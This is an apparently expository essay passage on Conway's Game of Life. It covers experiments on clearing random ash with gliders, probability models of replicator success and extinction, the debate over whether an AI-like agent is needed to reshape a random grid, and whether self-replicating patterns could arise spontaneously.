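Clearing a narrow path through debris looks possible. In the forum thread *Life inside the game of life*, a member called itaibn created long diagonal strips of random cells, let them settle, and fired gliders at the resulting debris from a fixed point. Gliders sent every 200 generations gradually opened a path, which took about 20 gliders, or 4,000 generations, to lengthen by one cell. Some paths reached 10,000 cells. Intervals of 1,000 generations also worked, but intervals of 100 and 30 did not seem to. The results varied enormously by chance, and itaibn warned that the tests were informal.

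Crystals and objects that absorb gliders can block a path. A crystal is a regular growth that may start when the first glider to reach a block hits it in the wrong way, and each new glider extends it back towards the gun. In itaibn's runs, the random debris around the path usually broke up the crystals. Objects that absorb gliders are harder to remove. The experiments showed that itaibn's first estimate, that a path could run for 2.6 million cells before meeting an eater, was far too high. The beacon, a common oscillator, can absorb any stream of gliders that arrives at regular intervals, though an irregular stream should be able to destroy it.

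A universal constructor can work from gliders that all travel along one path, as the 0E0P metacell does, so even a narrow path could carry a complete set of building instructions. But those gliders need a target at the far end and enough empty space around it for construction.

Attempts to clear wider strips have failed. itaibn alternated a thousand gliders on one path with a thousand on the next, thought at first that this worked, and reported in January 2015 that it didn't. Oscar Cunningham, commenting on Flint's essay, described slowly firing gliders along twenty adjacent paths. He had hoped that the average collision would remove more ash than it created, but it created more than it removed, and a "stalagmite" of ash grew towards the source of the gliders. Another commenter, JenniferRM, had got the same result with glider guns.

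These experiments show that a simple barrage of gliders fails, but they don't rule out other methods. The gliders arrived on a fixed schedule, regardless of what the previous one had done. A cleaner could instead wait for the result of each glider and adjust its next move.

### A cleaner that tests as it goes

A reply in *Life inside the game of life* outlined such a machine. It would work like this:

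1. The parent machine opens a narrow path and pushes a block along it to serve as a target.
2. Gliders hit the block and set off a reaction that makes a small spark beside one cell of the building site. In empty space, the reaction also returns a glider to the parent.
3. If the glider comes back on time, the parent moves on to the next cell.
4. If it doesn't, the parent clears the path again, sends out a new block and starts testing from the beginning.

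The parent only has to detect whether a reaction went as it would in empty space, so it never has to identify any object. If the spark hits an object, it may destroy it. If the collision causes an explosion instead, the explosion will probably turn an unusual object into common ones that the spark can destroy on the next round.

The plan depends on finding a spark that, on average, removes more debris than it creates across everything that turns up in ash. The reply's author thought this was barely conceivable and expected explosions would probably keep sending the machine back to the start. Some debris could also return a glider at the right moment, and the parent would then build on a site that wasn't clear. Ash from sparser random regions would probably be easier to clear.

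Known still objects are much less of an obstacle, because a machine with an accurate map could remove them with pairs of gliders like PK22's. Removing objects while flying past them is harder in some cases. The glossary on the website *Conway's Game of Life* notes that deleting a pond this way seems to take a convoy 89 cells wide, including an unusual spaceship of 273 cells, and that nobody knows how to delete some small objects this way.

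Dave Greene was more hopeful in the comments on Flint's essay. He wrote that builders had made very significant progress within a year, citing experiments from October 2021. He said the technology for clearing random ash wasn't "entirely proven yet" but looked much more likely to work than before. He thought it might be reliable enough for a very slow smiley-face builder to succeed more than 99% of the time. No one seems to have publicly demonstrated a machine clearing a large site in random ash since then.

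The case against clearing begins with sensing, because a probe in Life disturbs whatever it hits. In ash, the disturbance usually makes the debris grow, and nobody can predict how far it will spread or how long it will last. The debris has therefore changed by the time the agent has learned what was there. Active patches also throw out gliders in all directions, so the agent has to defend itself while it works. On this view, clearing a large area of ash is impossible in practice.

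The debris can also contain traps. Cunningham noted that ash may include a glider gun whose stream runs into an eater. The arrangement is harmless until a cleaner removes the eater and the stream of gliders continues towards the cleaner.

This is a strong argument against any plan that has to identify each object before removing it. It is weaker against the cleaner that tests as it goes, because that machine can make a mess and try again, as long as the mess usually shrinks. Experiments could test whether it shrinks on average. The barrages tested one crude method, and the mess did not usually shrink. Greene's report suggests that better methods may do better, but it contains no claim that any has succeeded.

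Even an agent that succeeds might take a very long time. In *Brief question about Conway's Game of Life and AI*, an earlier discussion on the same site as Flint's essay, one commenter thought a clever agent on an extremely sparse board could intercept incoming gliders and gradually remove debris. In dense debris, the commenter expected extremely slow progress at best, even if the agent started with a large safe area. Flint's deadline of 10⁶⁰ generations allows for very slow progress.

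### How often a replicator has to succeed

A machine that copies itself doesn't have to clear every site. The target in the reply that described the testing cleaner was a failure rate below one half, so that the number of replicators would still grow on average.

The figure of one half fits a simple model. Suppose each machine makes two attempts to copy itself and then stops for good. Each attempt succeeds with probability p, independently of the others. The average number of copies per machine is 2p, which is more than 1 only if p is more than 1/2. If p is 1/2 or less, the lineage is certain to die out eventually.

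Above 1/2, the line can still die out through bad luck near the beginning. Let q be the probability that the line of a single machine dies out. One attempt leads nowhere if it fails, which has probability 1 − p, or if it succeeds but the copy's own line later dies out, which has probability pq. Both attempts must lead nowhere, so

q = (1 − p + pq)²

The solutions are q = 1 and q = ((1 − p)/p)², and for p above 1/2 the smaller one is correct. If p is 0.6, then q = (0.4/0.6)² = 4/9, so a replicator that succeeds 60% of the time still has about a 44% chance that its line of descendants will die out.

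| Chance that an attempt succeeds | Average copies per machine | Chance that the line dies out |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.0 | 100% |
| 55% | 1.1 | 67% |
| 60% | 1.2 | 44% |
| 75% | 1.5 | 11% |
| 90% | 1.8 | 1% |

A designer can reduce this risk by starting with several machines. If ten start far apart, each with a 60% success rate, the chance that all ten lines die out is (4/9)¹⁰, or about 1 in 3,300, and Flint's square has room for vastly more than ten.

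The model overestimates later growth because it assumes that every machine has two free places to build. At a 60% success rate, it predicts an average of 1.2ⁿ machines after n rounds of copying. If each machine builds only in the places next to it, all its descendants after n rounds lie within a square of (2n + 1)² places. From round 51 onwards, the model predicts more machines than the square has places. By round 100, it predicts 83 million machines in 40,401 places.

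Most machines in a successful colony would therefore be surrounded by other machines, with nowhere to build. Only those near the edge could extend the colony, and many of them would have just one or two free places within reach. The colony would keep growing only if attempts at the edge succeeded more often than the simple model requires.

Failures also cause damage that the model ignores. A failed attempt leaves a half-built machine or the remains of an explosion where the next machine needs to build. The failure may also send gliders into the parent and into working machines nearby. Failures would then come in clusters, and one bad site could destroy part of the colony. A copy with a small fault could be worse than a failed one if it kept running and fired gliders in the wrong directions.

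### Intelligence or a fixed routine?

If a colony like this could clear Flint's grid, it might not be an AI in any ordinary sense. In the comments on Flint's essay, itaibn argued that settled ash is much the same everywhere, so a method that works in one place should work across the grid. Finding the method might take great intelligence, but the designer could supply that in advance. The machines would only have to follow the routine and keep track of their position so that they draw the right part of the face. If there is no way to control debris in Life, making the machines intelligent would not help.

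Flint replied that matter in our universe is also spread roughly evenly, yet a small device that could rearrange the cosmos would seem to need something like an AI. itaibn answered that our universe is uniform only at the largest scales. It has stars, planets and raindrops at scales between atoms and clusters of galaxies, and intelligence is useful because it can deal with that variety. Random Life has small debris and a uniform large-scale average, with little in between.

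Richard Ngo objected that the randomness that makes it hard to draw the face makes it equally hard to keep an AI running, so anyone who could build a stable AI could probably build a much simpler machine that draws the face. He also pointed out that trees and bacteria started small and reshaped the Earth. Flint accepted the example and said he had nearly called his idea "the life hypothesis", with "life-like" in place of "AI-like". That is a considerable concession, since bacteria are not intelligent in the usual sense.

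For Flint's random grid, I think itaibn and Ngo have the better argument. The testing cleaner senses and responds, but only as a thermostat does. It sends a signal, waits for a reply and chooses between two routines. The plan doesn't require it to form a hypothesis about its world. Vanessa Kosoy suggested a harder version of the question, in which the surroundings contain patterns that the machine has to discover. A fixed routine would be at a disadvantage there, and the AI hypothesis would be easier to defend.

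All these plans also have the machines clear the ground first and then copy themselves as if on a blank grid. A contributor to *Life inside the game of life* pointed out that living replicators instead exploit the uneven structure of the non-living world around them. A Life machine built on that principle would use the blocks and beehives it found as targets or parts, and would need a clear site only where the ash contained nothing it could use.

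## Would agents arise by themselves in a large enough random Life universe?

Living replicators had no designer, and *Winning Ways*, by Conway, Elwyn Berlekamp and Richard Guy, predicts that replicators in Life could arise without one too. According to the book, if a Life space is large enough and starts in a random state, "intelligent self-reproducing animals" will probably emerge eventually and populate parts of it.

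This existence argument relies on the size of the grid, because enough random cells will contain almost anything. In the arguments about computers and metacells, someone instead shows that a pattern exists by designing it.

### Conway's reasoning

Conway argued that self-reproducing patterns are possible in Life. William Poundstone's 1985 book *The Recursive Universe* goes through that proof in detail, according to Ghassaei (2020). Poundstone also reports why Conway expected living patterns to emerge, survive and evolve in a huge, very sparse random field, with roughly one live cell in a billion.

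Thomas's *Games, Life and the Game of Life* (2002), based on an interview with Conway, gives Conway's argument in his own words. Occasionally a creature that could reproduce would appear, and its descendants would start to populate the plane. Random junk would kill some of them and change others, mostly for the worse but sometimes for the better, so they would evolve by natural selection. Conway could even imagine the creatures becoming conscious.

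Inheritance is plausible because a replicator of von Neumann's type copies its own coded description. If a stray glider changed one instruction without stopping the machine, the offspring would inherit the change. But selection may not favour intelligence. In a comment on his own blog post, mmcirvin (2011) describes Evoloop, a descendant of Langton's loops in which collisions sometimes produce mutants. The loops compete for space, and those in the crowded middle quickly evolve to be smaller and breed faster.

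Life has a similar problem, because patterns there compete only for room. No population can grow faster than in proportion to t², where t is the number of generations, because Life's speed of light limits how far patterns can spread. Simple patterns called breeders, such as a moving machine that leaves a trail of glider guns, grow in proportion to t² on a blank grid, and they are much more likely than a complicated replicator to form by chance. mmcirvin therefore doubted that replicators would ever dominate, but added that breeders generally can't expand into junk and that a suitably adapted replicator might.

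### How large is large enough?

Oscar Cunningham gave a simple way to estimate this in the comments on Flint's essay. Suppose each cell starts live with probability 1/2. A particular arrangement of n cells then appears at any given place with probability 1/2ⁿ. An area of A cells has about A places to look, so the expected number of copies is

A / 2ⁿ

which is at least 1 when n is no more than log₂ A. A random area of a million cells, for example, should contain about 1,950 copies of any given three-by-three arrangement, since 2⁹ is 512.

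Flint's grid has 10⁶⁰ cells, and log₂ 10⁶⁰ is about 199, so we can expect the grid to contain any given block of up to 199 cells, which is enough for a square 14 cells across. Cunningham put the limit at 398 cells because he took the area to be 10¹²⁰ cells. He concluded that no rival AI would form in the random region, and the lower limit strengthens that conclusion.

| Pattern | Cells in its box | Random area needed, in cells |
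|---|---|---|
| Any given 14 × 14 square | 196 | 10⁵⁹ |
| Gosper gun, 36 × 9 | 324 | 10⁹⁸ |
| OTCA metapixel with its overlaps, 2,058 × 2,058 | 4,235,364 | About 10^1,275,000 |
| 0E0P metacell, 262,144 × 262,144 | 69 billion | About 10 to the power of 20.7 billion |

These figures are for exact copies. If K different arrangements of the n cells would do equally well, the expected number is K times as large, and the condition becomes n − log₂ K ≤ log₂ A. Nobody knows how many arrangements of a billion cells would count as an agent.

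The share of cells that start live also makes a large difference. If each cell is live with probability p, a pattern with k live cells in a box of n appears at a given place with probability

pᵏ(1 − p)ⁿ⁻ᵏ

Rendell's first Turing machine has 36,500 live cells in a box of 2.72 million cells. If half the cells in the grid start live, we can expect one copy in an area of about 10^819,000 cells. If one cell in 75 starts live, which is roughly the machine's own density, the area is about 10^84,000 cells. At Conway's density of one in a billion, it is about 10^328,500. Even a grid that sparse produces the machine more often than a half-full grid does, because most of the machine's box is empty.

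### Existing at the start and lasting

The estimate covers only generation 0. A metapixel that happened to form among random cells would immediately start taking damage, and a lasting machine needs suitable surroundings as well as the right parts.

Flint inferred that if an intelligent entity can fit into a billion cells, a random grid of 2^1,000,000,000 cells should contain one. Cunningham replied that the entity would probably also need his million-cell-thick border of blocks. That border would have over 4,000 times as many cells as the entity, so it would account for nearly all of the improbability of the two arising by chance.

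A blank border is guaranteed to protect a machine for a limited time. Rendell's machine takes 165,600 generations to double a row of two ones. If every cell within 165,600 cells of it starts dead, nothing from further away can reach it before it finishes, because nothing in Life travels faster than one cell per generation. The machine and its border cover about 111 billion cells. Including the border raises the area needed for one copy on a half-full random grid from 10^819,000 cells to about 10 to the power of 33 billion.

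Eppstein (2009), in *Growth and Decay in Life-Like Cellular Automata*, points out that every finite configuration occurs infinitely often in an infinite random grid. His example is a glider gun in the middle of an otherwise empty square a million cells across. The same must be true of a replicator in the middle of a blank square of any size, and if the square is large enough, the replicator can make any given number of copies before anything from outside reaches it. So self-reproducing patterns are certain to populate some parts of an infinite random grid for a while, and so are intelligent ones if an intelligent agent can run on a machine in Life at all.

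It is harder to say what happens when they reach the edge of the blank square. Eppstein notes that nobody knows whether a pattern that never becomes periodic can survive among the ash left by a random start. It is also unknown whether every cell in a random Life universe eventually becomes periodic with probability 1. If every cell does, no place stays inhabited forever, although a colony could still keep moving into new areas. Eppstein leaves open the possibility that something like an ecology would develop over sizes and times comparable to those of the physical universe.

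### Gosper's argument

A commenter on mmcirvin's post recalls that Gosper expected evolving replicators to dominate large random fields in the far future. Gosper thought robust replicators were possible. If they are, a large enough random grid contains some from the start, so they wouldn't have to form out of the initial turmoil. However rare, they would multiply and eventually take over.

The commenter doubted that any replicator could be robust enough and proposed a test. A designer picks a size N and builds a core N cells across inside a membrane N cells thick. The pattern runs twice, first on an empty field and then on one filled with random cells, for perhaps 100N or 1,000N generations each time. The design passes if the core ends in the same state both times. The commenter expected every design to fail because "Chaos is too radioactive".

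This test is harsher than necessary because it starts the machine right next to unsettled random cells. A very large grid also contains replicators with wide blank regions around them. By the time a colony of these replicators reached the edge of its blank region, the cells beyond would mostly have settled into ash. The colony would still have to build in that ash, and its replicators would have to multiply faster than they failed.

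Gosper's argument therefore needs no designer, but it still depends on a robust replicator being possible. In his reply to Shintyakov, Dave Greene similarly expected infinite fields of ash to stay stable unless some replicator could clean up ash extremely well. From experience, he thought reliable cleaning was very unlikely, but he warned that experience is a poor guide to a grid that contains every finite configuration.

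### Sparse grids

Conway's sparse field makes a replicator's task much easier. Nick Gotts, who in *Natural History of Conway's Game of Life* (2005) calls himself a Life "naturalist" rather than an engineer, has studied such fields by letting the probability ε that a cell starts live shrink towards zero. Eppstein (2018) explains his results.

Most live cells start out alone and die at once. What remains comes from rare clumps, and an object that needs k live cells close together has a density of roughly εᵏ. The last column shows the typical spacing when ε is one in a billion, ignoring constant factors:

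| Object | Live cells needed | Density | Typical spacing, in cells |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blocks and blinkers | 3 | ε³ | 3 × 10¹³ |
| Gliders | 5 | ε⁵ | 3 × 10²² |
| Block-laying switch engines | 10 | ε¹⁰ | 10⁴⁵ |

The trail of blocks behind a switch engine keeps growing until the engine hits something.

At this density, fewer than one in a trillion plots the size of a 0E0P metacell would contain a block or blinker. A replicator of that size would therefore succeed in almost every attempt to copy itself without clearing any ash, at least at first. The colony's main problem would be its rare failures, since one explosion could send gliders into the machines around it.

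The surroundings don't stay this quiet, however. A glider typically hits a block or blinker after about ε⁻³ generations, or 10²⁷ in this example. Gotts discovered that some of these collisions release new gliders, which hit other objects and may send gliders back to the site of the first collision. Some of these series of collisions build switch engines.

If nothing interfered with them, these sequences would raise the density of switch engines from ε¹⁰ towards ε⁵. Each engine would leave a trail about ε⁻³ long, giving blocks a density of ε⁵ × ε⁻³ = ε². That is far higher than their initial density of ε³, so the trails must begin to interfere with one another before the engines reach ε⁵, and the calculation stops being valid.

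Gotts proved that either growth started by these collisions eventually makes the whole population significantly denser than it was at first, or the growing patterns that the collisions create become denser than those already in the starting field. Eppstein suggests that the engines may crash into one another's trails, which would divide the plane into closed compartments where activity eventually stops. He compares this with the rule B017/S1, in which two adjacent live cells form a replicator. Lines of these replicators take over sparse random grids, but they usually block one another and turn into oscillators. In Life, however, some unknown pattern might prevent the compartments from forming or break through them.

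So sparse Life can build things that were not there at the start, which supports Conway's idea that complexity would emerge. The 15-glider construction starts with only 75 live cells, so the right arrangement appears at the start with a density of about ε⁷⁵, whatever the gliders go on to build. A complete replicator with a million live cells appears at the start with a density of only about ε^1,000,000. If ε is small enough, gliders will therefore build far more of these replicators than appear by chance at the start. But the construction needs such a long clear path that live cells would have to be vastly rarer than one in a billion.

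### Has anyone seen it happen?

Hintze and Bohm (2025), in *Rethinking Self-Replication*, write that no one has shown self-replicating patterns arising spontaneously in Life from a random start, and they consider Life a poor place to study how replicators emerge. This is only weak evidence against the claim in *Winning Ways*, because random experiments cover so little space. Eppstein cites experiments by Achim Flammenkamp in which the figure-8, a small oscillator with a period of eight, appeared once in 33 million objects. A replicator could be common enough to eventually fill an enormous universe and still never appear in a search of this size.

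Replicators do appear without a designer in Outlier, another two-state automaton in which each cell responds to its eight neighbours. Yang found the rule in 2024 by searching hundreds of thousands of rules for unusual behaviour. Hintze and Bohm started it from a seed of five live cells, rather than a random grid, and traced which live cells caused which. They counted a cluster as a replicator only if it produced at least two copies of itself, neither of which depended on the other. The third cluster to appear met this test, and within 10,000 steps its descendants spanned 15 generations. It copied itself through several separate groups of cells that split and merged, with no coded description like the one in von Neumann's machine. Lines that took 675 steps to copy themselves left fewer descendants than lines that took 778, because the faster lines spread in directions where they were more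 likely to collide.
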